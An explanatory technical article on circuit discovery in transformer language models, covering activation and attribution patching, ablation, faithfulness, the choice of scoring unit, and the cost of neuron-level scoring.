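# Scoring heads, channels and neurons in circuit discovery for language models

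## What a circuit is and how a component's importance is measured

Circuit discovery is a family of methods for finding the parts of a trained language model that produce one particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. The researcher chooses a behaviour narrow enough to measure, such as making a verb agree with its subject, scores each part of the model for how much it contributes, and keeps the high-scoring parts. These parts and the connections between them form the circuit for that behaviour. Researchers first looked for circuits to explain models, and some now also use the scores to modify the models. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that passes a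 circuit's scores to routines that prune a model, store parts of it at lower numerical precision or retrain selected weights.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. Such a model takes a text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, and this vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every later part of the model reads from and adds to. A stack of layers then updates the stream. Each layer holds an attention sublayer, which consists of several attention heads working side by side, followed by an MLP sublayer (short for multi-layer perceptron). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update in two lines, leaving out the normalisation steps:

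x_mid = x + head_1(x) + … + head_H(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

A head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for the current token and each earlier one, forms a weighted sum of what it extracts from the stream at those positions, and multiplies the sum by an output matrix to bring it back to the width of the stream. An MLP sublayer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the sublayer's neurons. After the last layer, another matrix turns the stream into one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability.

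Because every update is an addition, the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier heads and MLP sublayers have added. A head in layer 9 can therefore receive a contribution directly from a head in layer 2. This makes it natural to draw the model as a graph whose nodes are whole heads and whole MLP sublayers (the components), with an edge from each node to every later node that reads its output. GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model used in most early circuit work, has 144 heads (12 in each of its 12 layers) and 12 MLP sublayers. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) defines a circuit as the smallest subgraph whose behaviour on a task stays faithful to that of the whole model.

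### Clean and corrupt inputs, and activation patching

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard example of such a task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model receives the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that is not repeated. The usual measure of success is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues found that, across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

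That prompt is the clean input. To find which parts of the model respond to the repeated name, we need a second prompt that doesn't repeat a name but is otherwise as similar as possible. Hanna and colleagues create this corrupt input by changing the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens because the method compares activations (the values that parts of the model take during a run) position by position.

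Activation patching combines the two runs. The researcher runs the model on the corrupt prompt and stores the activations, then runs it on the clean prompt but replaces one head's output with the stored value and lets everything downstream recompute. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupt one, and patching one head lowers the clean figure to 2.3. That head's effect is 1.2. Patching measures only how a head contributes to the contrast between these two prompts. A head that only tracks grammar gives nearly the same output in both runs, so patching it changes almost nothing, even if the head is useful in general.

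Other names for the technique include causal tracing, resample ablation and interchange intervention, according to Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, placing clean activations in the corrupt run to see how much of the behaviour returns. The two directions can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary", corrupting one of them in the clean run has no effect, but restoring one in the corrupt run brings back the whole behaviour. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the choice of metric and corruption method can also change the conclusions drawn about the same model.

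Something like the case of the two interchangeable heads occurs in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues identified three heads in that model that copy the right name to the output. When they switched off all three, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads that had not been copying the name began to do so. A low score for a single part can therefore mean either that the part is irrelevant or that another part can replace it.

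### Attribution patching: estimating the effect from a gradient

Patching needs a separate run of the model for every part it tests. Attribution patching instead estimates the effects of all parts at once, and most scores in current use are derived from it. Here, a unit is anything that receives a single score, whether it is a head, an MLP sublayer or something smaller.

Let x be the activation of one unit and M(x) the logit difference as a function of that activation, with the rest of the clean run held fixed. Activation patching measures the drop M(x_clean) − M(x_corrupt). A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean activation treats M as a straight line:

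M(x_corrupt) ≈ M(x_clean) + (x_corrupt − x_clean) · ∇M(x_clean)

Here ∇M is the gradient, the vector of slopes of M with respect to each coordinate of x. Rearranging gives the score:

s = (x_clean − x_corrupt) · ∇M(x_clean)

Suppose the head from the example above has an output of only two coordinates, (2, 1) in the clean run and (0.5, 1) in the corrupt run, and that the gradient is (0.7, 4). Then s = 1.5 × 0.7 + 0 × 4 = 1.05, against a true effect of 1.2. The second coordinate has the steeper slope but adds nothing to the score, because it does not change between the prompts. A positive score means that the unit pushes towards "Mary", a negative one that it pushes towards "John". Rankings normally use the absolute value, so that strong opponents of the right answer stay in the circuit too. (Some papers work with a loss, which is minus the metric, and write the difference the other way round.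 The two changes of sign cancel.)

Running the model once on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives ∇M for every unit. In practice, researchers average the scores over many prompt pairs.

The scores so far have been for nodes. Patching a node changes its output for everything downstream, whereas patching an edge changes only what one particular later node receives. The input of a node v is a sum that includes the output of an earlier node u, so the effect of the edge between them can be estimated in the same way, as the difference in u's output times the gradient with respect to v's input. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) calls this edge attribution patching (EAP). Edge scores give more information about how components work together, since a list of nodes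 doesn't show which connections mattered, while a list of edges can always be reduced to the nodes it touches. There are many more edges than nodes to score. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if the query, key and value inputs of each head count separately.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP's estimates with real patching, edge by edge, in a small model that completes Python documentation strings. The agreement was weak (R² = 0.27), and the line of best fit suggested that EAP overestimated the effects by about a factor of two. EAP still beat the established search method on two of three tasks at recovering circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand. A selector (any rule that ranks units by importance) may place the right units near the top without accurately estimating the size of their effects. However, Syed and colleagues point out that the hand-made circuits used as the standard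 are imperfect.

Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that the error arises mostly outside the patched unit, as later layers respond to the change in its activation. The largest term that the straight line leaves out is ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the gradient changes. In their measurements, curvature computed from the patched unit alone, for example from the shape of an MLP neuron's nonlinear function, had almost no correlation with the real curvature (r = 0.04), and correcting with it made the estimates worse than no correction.

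### Saturation, and why EAP-IG averages gradients

The straight-line estimate fails most clearly when a function saturates, meaning it rises and then goes flat. Suppose a unit's activation is a single number x, and the metric equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. The activation is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupt run. Patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the unit matters a good deal. But the curve is flat at x = 3, so the gradient is zero and the score is 3 × 0 = 0.

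EAP also gives every unit a score of zero when the metric is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a popular choice that measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. In the unpatched run, this distance is at its minimum of zero, so all its gradients are zero.

Hanna and colleagues take their remedy from integrated gradients, an older technique for scoring the input tokens of a network. EAP-IG, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, keeps the activation difference but averages the gradient over m points on the way from the corrupt input to the clean one:

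s = (x_clean − x_corrupt) · (1/m) Σ ∇M(point k), for k = 1, …, m

In the saturated example with m = 5, the points lie at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. Only the first lies on the slope, so the average gradient is 0.2 and the score is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. With fifty points the score would be 0.96, close to the true effect of 1. For simplicity, the example moves the activation itself along a line. EAP-IG instead blends the token vectors of the two prompts at the model's input, which changes each internal activation in turn. Hanna and colleagues settled on m = 5 as enough in practice.

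They then compared circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and real activation patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small, judging each circuit by how much of the model's behaviour it preserved on its own. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits did not work at all until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP sublayer, without which little else functions. EAP-IG avoided this problem and also did clearly better than EAP on a task about capitals and countries. On IOI, with the logit difference as metric, both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6 of the model's behaviour, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 0.8. EAP-IG also did not reproduce the sizes of the patching effects consistently better than EAP. Its advantage seems to lie in the fifty or so strongest edges, where it agrees more closely with real patching.

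Zhang and Wang repair the estimate by adding the missing curvature term. In the saturated example, adding it only at the clean point would not help, because the curvature there is also zero. Their stronger variant therefore also takes several steps between the two activations. In their own comparisons, it matched or beat integrated gradients with less computation. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradient with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation, another attribution technique.

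### Switching units off, and the faithfulness of a circuit

High scores do not prove that the chosen units can perform the task on their own. To test that, the researcher leaves the circuit intact and ablates the rest of the model. Ablation replaces activations with values that should carry no information about the task, and the choice of values affects the result.

Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. This is simple, but the unit may never take that value normally, and later components may rely on its usual output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and preferred mean ablation, which inserts the unit's average activation over a set of reference prompts, in their case IOI sentences with three unrelated names. The average output of a name-copying head still carries the information that a name belongs here, but not which name. Patching inserts the activation from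 one particular corrupt prompt, so it removes only the information that distinguishes the clean prompt from the corrupt one.

An argument for patching is that it inserts a value the model really produces, whereas zeros and averages can push later layers into states that never occur in normal use. But patching does not always work better. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) tested their search method on two tiny transformers built to carry out a known program. The method did badly with activations from corrupt inputs but recovered the program's circuit perfectly with zeros.

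The usual summary of such a test is the normalised faithfulness

F = (y_circuit − y_corrupt) / (y_clean − y_corrupt)

where y_clean and y_corrupt are the metric for the whole model on the two inputs, and y_circuit is the metric on the clean input when only the circuit is left intact. With the earlier figures, 3.5 and 0.5, the denominator is 3. A circuit that reaches a logit difference of 2.9 has F = 2.4 / 3 = 0.8, and one that reaches only 0.5 has F = 0, no better than the whole model on the corrupt prompt. A circuit that ends at −0.4 has F = −0.9 / 3 = −0.3, and it now prefers "John". Values above 1 are possible as well, for instance when the circuit leaves out heads that work against the right answer.

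Seth and colleagues report negative values unchanged and interpret them as an inversion of the behaviour, not as measurement error. However, a negative value does not always mean that the behaviour is inverted. A circuit with a logit difference of 0.2 would have F = −0.1 but would still give "Mary" the higher logit, though by a smaller margin than the full model does on the corrupt prompt. The formula also becomes unreliable when y_clean and y_corrupt are nearly equal, because the denominator is then close to zero.

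Two faithfulness scores are comparable only if they were measured with the same ablation method. Seth and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the ablation method reversed the ranking of discovery methods, so their library reports faithfulness under several kinds of ablation. A circuit with a high F may still be incomplete, because it can lack the spare heads that the full model would use if other heads were removed.

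### Why early work scored whole heads

Researchers were scoring heads before circuit discovery began. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) tested how many heads a trained transformer needs by setting the output of each head to zero, one at a time. In an English–French translation model, removing a head made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder (the half that reads the source sentence), and for four of those eight, removal improved the translations. To remove many heads together, they ranked them by a score that is quick to compute, the absolute value of the head's output times the gradient of the loss, averaged over examples. This is essentially attribution patching with zero in place of the corrupt activation. Using this score, they removed 20 per cent of the heads from the translation model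 and 40 per cent from BERT, a language model from Google, without noticeable harm. The whole head was the obvious unit for this purpose because it has its own weight matrices, and removing it makes the model smaller and, at large batch sizes, faster.

Wang and colleagues chose heads for a different reason. They wanted an explanation that a person could follow, and a head's attention pattern shows which tokens it attends to. They worked backwards from the logits, patching the path from each head to the next known part of the mechanism, and then studied the heads that mattered. The resulting IOI circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Some detect that "John" has occurred before, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and the name-copying heads then output the remaining name. With everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, the logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56,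 so the circuit kept 87 per cent of it. This percentage is a plain ratio with no corrupt baseline, and is not the same quantity as F.

Wang and colleagues left the MLP sublayers switched on throughout. They noted that GPT-2 small could do without any one of them except the first, but that removing all the later ones together destroyed the behaviour. The best-known circuit in the field therefore describes only the attention heads, while much of the rest of the model stays active.

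This work took a lot of manual patching, which Conmy and colleagues automated in an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts from the full graph of edges and moves from the output towards the input. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the edge's activation with its corrupt value, and measures how much the KL divergence from the full model's predictions grows. If the growth is below a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently; otherwise it keeps the edge. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. Because each test runs on the graph left by earlier removals, ACDC can detect that an edge has become important after its substitute was removed, which scores computed separately for each edge cannot show. However, ACDC requires a run of the model for every edge, and its result depends somewhat on the order of the tests.

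When GPT-2 small had to complete a span of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The method was less reliable on other tasks, and its results depended strongly on the metric and the corrupt inputs.

Conmy and colleagues list choosing the graph as a separate step, which the researcher must complete before searching for a circuit. The graph's nodes can be heads and MLP sublayers, or individual neurons. The formula for s works for either, because it needs only an activation in two runs and a gradient, but using neurons requires many more scores. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) study five models and count between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP sublayers per model, compared with between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. A single score for an MLP sublayer cannot show whether its effect comes from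 a few neurons or from small contributions by thousands, while scoring each neuron may split a mechanism into pieces too small to recognise.

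## The units that receive scores, and how scores at different levels relate

The attribution formula works for an activation of any size, so the researcher has to choose how much of the model each score covers and where in the computation to read the activation. "Neuron-level" scores in different papers are based on activations read at different points. In one model, the choice of point alone can change the number of units by a factor of 18.

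### From blocks to neurons

The largest unit in common use is the block, which is a whole attention or MLP sublayer. The next level down is the component, which is either a single attention head or a whole MLP block. Heads divide into channels, the individual coordinates of a head's output vector, and MLP blocks divide into neurons, the entries of the hidden vector after the nonlinear function. Scoring at the neuron level means giving separate scores to channels, neurons or both.

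The number of units grows quickly at finer levels. Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, has 16 layers, a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide, 32 heads per layer with 64 channels each, and 8,192 neurons per MLP sublayer, according to its configuration file on Hugging Face. That makes 32 blocks, two per layer. The model has 528 components (16 × 32 heads plus 16 MLP sublayers) and 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 MLP neurons.

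The word "neuron" has no fixed meaning in this literature. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) works with blocks, heads and three kinds of neuron: "attention neurons", and the neurons of the first and second linear layers of an MLP sublayer. The outputs of the second linear layer go straight into the residual stream, so most researchers would not call them neurons. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for these outputs. It counts 768 neurons per layer in GPT-2 small, or 9,216 in all, although the hidden vectors of the same sublayers have 36,864 entries in total.

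### Where the activation is read

CircuitKIT, the library that Seth and colleagues describe, can measure an MLP sublayer at two points. By default, it reads the vector that the sublayer adds to the residual stream, which has 2,048 coordinates in Llama-3.2-1B. It can instead read the hidden vector after the nonlinear function, which has 8,192 coordinates in the same model. Seth and colleagues made the residual output the default because it uses fewer computing resources and treats heads and MLP sublayers alike, as components that write to the residual stream.

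Heads also have two possible measuring points. In Llama-3.2-1B, a head's weighted sum of value vectors (what it extracts from each position) has 64 coordinates before the output matrix and 2,048 after it. Seth and colleagues name both points together and describe a unit as "a single head-dimension channel", which suggests 64 units per head. Their count for Llama-3.2-1B doesn't fit this description. They report 1,179,648 neuron-level units, with the MLP sublayers read after the nonlinear function, and

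16 × 32 × 2,048 + 16 × 8,192 = 1,048,576 + 131,072 = 1,179,648

Each head must therefore have received 2,048 scores, one for every coordinate after the output matrix. The library's module for steering a model also attaches after the output matrix, and Seth and colleagues say that it works on the same channels that discovery scores. For Llama-3.2-1B, the possible combinations give these totals:

| Heads read | MLP read at its residual output | MLP read after the nonlinear function |
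|---|---|---|
| Before the output matrix (64 per head) | 65,536 | 163,840 |
| After the output matrix (2,048 per head) | 1,081,344 | 1,179,648 |

The measuring point also changes the share of units that belong to attention heads rather than MLPs. Heads account for 89 per cent of the units in the run with 1,179,648 units, but would account for 20 per cent with 64 channels per head. Removing the lowest-scoring 30 per cent of all units at different measuring points can therefore produce quite different circuits from the same model, even though both would carry the label "neuron level, sparsity 0.3".

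In another experiment in the same paper, Qwen2.5-1.5B, an Alibaba model with 28 layers and a residual stream 1,536 wide, has 43,008 neuron-level units. This number equals 28 × 1,536, so the units could be either the heads' channels before the output matrix (12 heads of 128 channels per layer) or the residual outputs of the MLP sublayers, but not both, which would total 86,016. The unit totals for the two models are therefore not comparable.

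Reading a head after its output matrix gives more scores but no more information about the head, because the 2,048 numbers after the matrix are all computed from the 64 before it. The output can therefore vary in at most 64 independent directions, so patching only one of the 2,048 coordinates usually produces a vector that the head could not have produced on any input.

The choice of measuring point also matters when changing the model, because each point corresponds to different weights. Deleting an MLP neuron shrinks the sublayer by removing one row or column from each of its matrices. Deleting a channel before the output matrix shrinks a head similarly, but in Llama-3.2-1B the 32 heads in each layer share 8 sets of value vectors, so the weights that compute a value channel can be removed only if the channel is unimportant in all four heads that use it. A low score for a coordinate after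 the output matrix can justify zeroing the weights through which one head writes to that coordinate, but the coordinate itself must remain because it belongs to the residual stream, which every component shares.

Seth and colleagues present neuron-level scores as having the advantage of matching the units their application modules act on. For MLP sublayers, the scores match those units only if they are read after the nonlinear function, which is not the default. One of their pruning methods uses an existing tool, LLM-Pruner, which removes hidden MLP neurons individually but attention heads whole, so each head's channel scores must first be combined back into a single number.

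### Why hidden neurons give smaller circuits

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compared circuits built from hidden MLP neurons with circuits built from coordinates of the MLP output. Averaged over four tasks, the hidden-neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller, even though an MLP sublayer in a model like Llama-3.2-1B has four times as many hidden neurons as output coordinates.

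The paper's hypothesis is that hidden neurons form a privileged basis and output coordinates do not. Suppose someone rotates the residual stream, replacing its 2,048 coordinates with 2,048 mixtures of them, and adjusts every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream to undo the change. The model still computes the same function, apart from details of the normalisation, but every coordinate has a different score, and a mechanism that occupied one coordinate may be spread over hundreds. Nobody can do this to the hidden vector of an MLP sublayer, because the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, so mixing the entries before it gives a different result from mixing them after it.

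The channels of an attention head have no privileged basis. A head applies no nonlinear function between its value vectors and its output matrix, so one could rotate its 64 channels, adjust the value and output matrices to match, and get exactly the same output. Training may still favour certain coordinates, but the architecture doesn't require it to. A high score for a single MLP neuron is therefore easier to interpret than a high score for a single attention channel.

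### A component's score is the sum of its parts

Written out coordinate by coordinate, with d for the difference between a head's clean and corrupt output and g for the gradient, the head's attribution score is

s = d · g = d₁g₁ + d₂g₂ + … + dₙgₙ

Each term on the right is the score that one coordinate would receive as its own unit. A component's score is therefore exactly the sum of its channels' scores, and an MLP sublayer's score is the sum of its output coordinates' scores. This follows from the definition of the dot product, provided all coordinates use the same gradient from the same run. The equality still holds after summing over token positions and averaging over prompts, but not if absolute values are taken before summing. The equality also holds for EAP-IG, as long as the averaged gradient uses the same points for every coordinate.

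The sum is also the same on both sides of a linear output matrix. Write z for the head's vector before the matrix and y = Wz for the vector after it. The differences obey d_y = W d_z, and by the chain rule the gradients obey g_z = Wᵀ g_y. Therefore

d_z · g_z = d_z · (Wᵀ g_y) = (W d_z) · g_y = d_y · g_y

The individual scores can still look completely different. Take a head with two channels before the matrix and three coordinates after it:

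- The matrix computes y₁ = z₁ + z₂, y₂ = z₁ − 2z₂ and y₃ = z₂.
- The channels differ between the prompts by d_z = (2, 1), so the output differs by d_y = (3, 0, 1).
- The gradient after the matrix is g_y = (1, 4, −1), which gives scores of 3, 0 and −1, with a sum of 2.
- The gradient before the matrix is g_z = (5, −8), which gives scores of 10 and −8, also with a sum of 2.

Scoring a head after its output matrix shows one coordinate with a moderate positive score, while scoring it before the matrix shows two channels with large scores of opposite sign. Both descriptions are correct, and the head's total score is 2 in either case. The same derivation applies to an MLP sublayer because its second matrix is linear. In Llama-3.2-1B, the scores of an MLP sublayer's 8,192 hidden neurons add up to the same total as those of its 2,048 output coordinates.

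The identity does not hold across a nonlinear function. Suppose a neuron's function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its input is 1 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupt one, so its outputs are 1 and 0. If the gradient at the output is 2, the score there is the difference in outputs times the gradient, or 1 × 2 = 2. The function's slope at the clean input is 1, so the gradient at the input is also 2, but the inputs differ by 4 and the score is 4 × 2 = 8. The true effect is 2 if everything downstream is linear. This is a good reason to score neurons after the nonlinear function, where its curvature cannot distort the estimate.

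Within a layer, the scores of larger units are also sums of smaller units' scores. An attention block outputs the sum of its heads' outputs, so its score is the sum of their scores. A node's score is likewise the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges, because the gradients at the later inputs add up to the gradient at the node. Scores from different layers should not be added, because a head in layer 2 may affect the answer partly through a head in layer 9, and the sum would count that part of the effect twice.

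### Cancellation

Summing loses information because positive and negative scores cancel. Here are two heads with four channels each:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | +5 | −4 | +1 | 0 | 2 |
| Head B | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 3 |

Ranking heads by their component-level scores selects B if the circuit has room for only one head. With room for two channels, ranking channels by absolute value selects the first two channels of A, so the two circuits have no units in common even though both rankings use the same eight numbers.

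Which circuit is more useful depends on what the researcher wants to do with it. Someone who can only remove whole heads should prefer to remove A, since that lowers the logit difference by an estimated 2 units, while removing B lowers it by 3. Someone who can remove single channels can do better by deleting the second channel of A, which raises the logit difference by an estimated 4. Ranking by absolute value would obscure this option, because the −4 channel would be near the top of the list of units to keep. The two channels selected from A under that ranking contribute only +1 between them, less than the three active channels of B.

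Cancellation is likely to be strong in large components. If a component had n parts with scores of equal size and random signs, its signed total would typically be about √n times the size of one score, while the sum of the absolute values would be n times that size. The signed total would be around an eighth of the absolute total for a head with 64 channels, and about 1 per cent for an MLP sublayer with 8,192 neurons. Real scores are neither equal nor random, so these figures indicate only the direction of the effect. But mixed signs do seem to be usual. Yan and colleagues found that in all the models they examined, about half of the heads or MLP outputs raised their metric and the rest lowered it.

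Adding absolute values would prevent cancellation, but the total would then depend on where the scores are measured. The head in the matrix example has an absolute total of 18 before its output matrix and 4 after it. Absolute totals also grow with the number of parts, which favours MLP sublayers over heads. Dividing by the number of parts removes that advantage but makes even signed scores depend on the measuring point. The average signed score of a Llama-3.2-1B head is 32 times smaller after the output matrix than before it, because the same total is divided by 2,048 instead of 64. CircuitKIT's default has a practical advantage here because it gives every component 2,048 coordinates.

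For attention channels, cancellation depends partly on the choice of coordinates. For any single pair of prompts, one could rotate the channels of head A so that the first axis points along the difference between the clean and corrupt outputs. Only the first channel would then change between the prompts, so it would receive the whole score of 2 and the others would receive zero. No single rotation does this for many different prompts, and deleting the −4 channel in the unrotated model would still have its own effect. Even so, finding opposing parts in a head is weaker evidence about the head than the same finding is about an MLP sublayer, whose neurons cannot be rotated.

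Scores can also cancel across prompts. A unit that scores +3 on half of the prompts and −3 on the other half has an average score of zero, although it matters on every prompt. Michel and colleagues avoided this by taking the absolute value of each example's score before averaging. But they first summed over the head's coordinates, so contributions within a head could still cancel.

Deriving channel scores from a component's score is harder than the reverse, because different channel scores can have the same sum. For example, +5, −4, +1 and 0 add up to 2, but so do four scores of 0.5. Splitting the total evenly gives every channel in a component the same score, so there is no basis for choosing among them. It also favors channels in smaller components. If a head and an MLP sublayer in Llama-3.2-1B both score 2, each of the head's 64 channels receives 0.031 and each of the sublayer's 8,192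 neurons receives 0.00024, so every channel of the head outranks every neuron. Giving each channel or neuron its component's full score instead produces thousands of ties, and the "neuron-level" circuit again consists of whole components.

### Where the sum fails: exact patching

The summation identity is a statement about estimates. The effects that exact patching measures need not add up.

Suppose a component has two units and the metric is the product of their activations, M = x₁x₂, with clean values 2 and 3 and corrupt values of zero. Patching either unit, or both, lowers the metric from 6 to 0. Each unit therefore has an effect of 6, and the two effects add up to 12, but the effect of patching both is only 6. The component's gradient score equals the sum of its units' scores, 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12, which is twice its true effect. When units are interchangeable, the sum can instead be too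 low. If M is the larger of x₁ and x₂, and both go from 1 to 0, patching one changes nothing, but patching both lowers M by 1.

The curvature term from the previous section describes such cases to second order. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the differences between clean and corrupt values, and H₁₂ the mixed second derivative, which measures how much the slope for one unit changes when the other moves. Then

joint effect − sum of single effects ≈ −δ₁H₁₂δ₂

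In the product example, H₁₂ is 1, so the formula gives −2 × 3 × 1 = −6, which equals 6 − 12. A score that uses a single gradient omits any interaction between two units.

Averaging the gradient can make the scores sum to the joint effect. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 3), the average gradients are 1.5 and 1, so both units score 3 and the scores sum to the true joint effect of 6. Seth and colleagues cite this property, called completeness, in favour of EAP-IG. It holds exactly when the units themselves move along the line. Hanna and colleagues instead blend the prompts at the model's input, which guarantees completeness only for the input vectors. Even when the units do move along the line, their individual scores no longer match the results of individual patching, where each unit had an effect of 6.

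Interactions arise wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on its activations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* deals with three such operations: normalisation divides each coordinate by the overall size of the vector, the SiLU function in Llama's MLP sublayers multiplies its input by a factor computed from that input, and attention multiplies value vectors by weights that depend on the residual stream. The paper's method holds the divisor, the factor and the weights constant at their observed values. Contributions then combine by addition at each step, which makes the scores easier to add up. In the real model, however, all three quantities still change when someone patches a unit.

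### Patching heads and MLP sublayers together

Yan and colleagues measured interactions directly by patching two parts of GPT-2 small at once and subtracting the two single effects from the joint effect. Their main task concerns gender bias. After "The technician told the customer that she", the continuation "could pay with cash" fits the stereotype and "had completed the repair" goes against it. The corrupt prompt replaces "she" with "he". The effect of a patch is the odds of the second continuation against the first with the patch, divided by the same odds without it, minus one. A value of 0 means no effect, 1 means the odds doubled, and the value cannot fall below −1.

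Yan and colleagues patch a head's attention weights rather than its output vector. For pairs of heads in layers 6, 8 and 9, the joint effect deviated from the sum of the individual effects by between about −0.0004 and +0.0048. The largest effect of any single head on the same dataset was 0.105, so head effects were nearly additive on this measure. For pairs of MLP sublayers, on another dataset, the deviations ranged from −36.84 to +10.93. The paper's introduction refers to neurons here, but the experiment patched entire sublayers.

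Some of the deviation from additivity could come from the metric alone. Suppose one patch multiplies the odds by 41, another divides them by 10, and neither influences the other. Measured as relative changes in the odds, the single effects are +40 and −0.9. The joint effect is 4.1 − 1 = 3.1, which is 36 less than the sum of the single effects. On a logarithmic scale, such as the logit difference, the two effects would add exactly.

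The comparison of selection methods is more convincing evidence of interaction. If each patch multiplied the odds independently, the units with the largest individual effects would form the best set, apart from distortions from averaging over examples. Yan and colleagues compared this method, top-k selection, with a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the unit that helps most given those already chosen, and with their own method, which trains a soft mask over all units at once. The differences were modest in GPT-2 small. With 40 per cent of the heads selected on the WinoGender dataset, top-k reached 0.044, greedy search 0.050 and the trained mask 0.049.

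Llama-3.2-1B behaved differently. As the selection grew from 10 to 40 per cent of the heads, the effect of the top-k set fell from 0.450 to 0.366, while that of the trained mask rose from 0.366 to 2.449. Adding heads that looked useful one at a time made the set worse. (The figures for 10 per cent also contradict the paper's claim that its method beats top-k for every model and every size of selection.)

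The gap was larger for MLP outputs. When the methods could select up to 15 per cent of these coordinates in GPT-2 small, top-k reached an odds ratio of 141 and the trained mask reached 8,655. The natural logarithms of these ratios are about 5 and 9, which is a clear but much less dramatic difference. An odds ratio in the thousands probably reflects a near-zero probability for the stereotypical continuation more than it reflects gender bias in the ordinary sense.

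Yan and colleagues also put heads and MLP outputs into one pool, and their method picked MLP outputs almost exclusively. GPT-2 medium has 24,576 MLP outputs and 384 heads, and patching the MLP outputs together also has a stronger effect. When the researchers grouped each layer's MLP outputs into a single unit, the method selected both heads and MLP units. In LLaMA-13B, on a task about variables in simple arithmetic, a set of ten contained eight heads and two MLP sublayers. A ranking across levels therefore depends on how the researcher divides up the model, even if the scores are accurate.

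There are too many interactions to check one pair at a time. The 528 components of Llama-3.2-1B form 139,128 pairs, and its 1,179,648 neuron-level units form about 696 billion.

### Learned masks

Training a mask can account for interactions between units without listing them. Haider and colleagues give every unit a mask value m between 0 and 1 and replace its activation with m × clean + (1 − m) × corrupt. They then train all the masks together to make the circuit behave like the full model, with a penalty for each unit it keeps. If two channels are interchangeable, training tends to keep only one, because keeping both adds to the penalty without improving the behaviour. Scoring one channel at a time could give both a score of zero.

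Mask values do not add up across levels. A head that is kept has a mask close to 1, whether the answer depends entirely on it or it contributes just enough to be kept, and whether it keeps three channels or sixty. Haider and colleagues instead connect the levels with a rule that removing a block or head also removes everything inside it. A channel therefore stays only if its own mask, its head's mask and its block's mask all keep it.

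Removing a sublayer also removes its units, so the reported percentages overlap. On IOI in GPT-2, the masks removed 50 per cent of the MLP sublayers and 73.6 per cent of the units in the MLPs' first layers. The removed sublayers account for 50 of those 73.6 percentage points. The unit-level masks removed about 47 per cent of the units in the remaining sublayers.

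## What finer scoring costs in time and memory

Llama-3.2-1B has about 2,200 times as many neuron-level units as components. Whether scoring them also takes 2,200 times as long depends on the method.

### How the cost grows with the number of units

For N units, exact activation patching needs N forward passes (runs of the model on a prompt) per prompt pair, plus one more to store the corrupt activations. Not counting that extra pass, scoring the components of Llama-3.2-1B takes 528 passes per prompt pair, and scoring its neuron-level units takes 1,179,648. If a pass takes 10 milliseconds and the researcher uses 256 prompt pairs, scoring takes about 23 minutes for the components and 35 days for the neuron-level units. Processing several prompts at once shortens both times but doesn't change the ratio between them.

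Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, whatever N is. EAP-IG adds a forward and a backward pass for each point at which it takes a gradient, but the number of points doesn't depend on N either. Scoring more units can only add to the work of multiplying activation differences by gradients and storing the results, which takes little time and memory compared with running the model.

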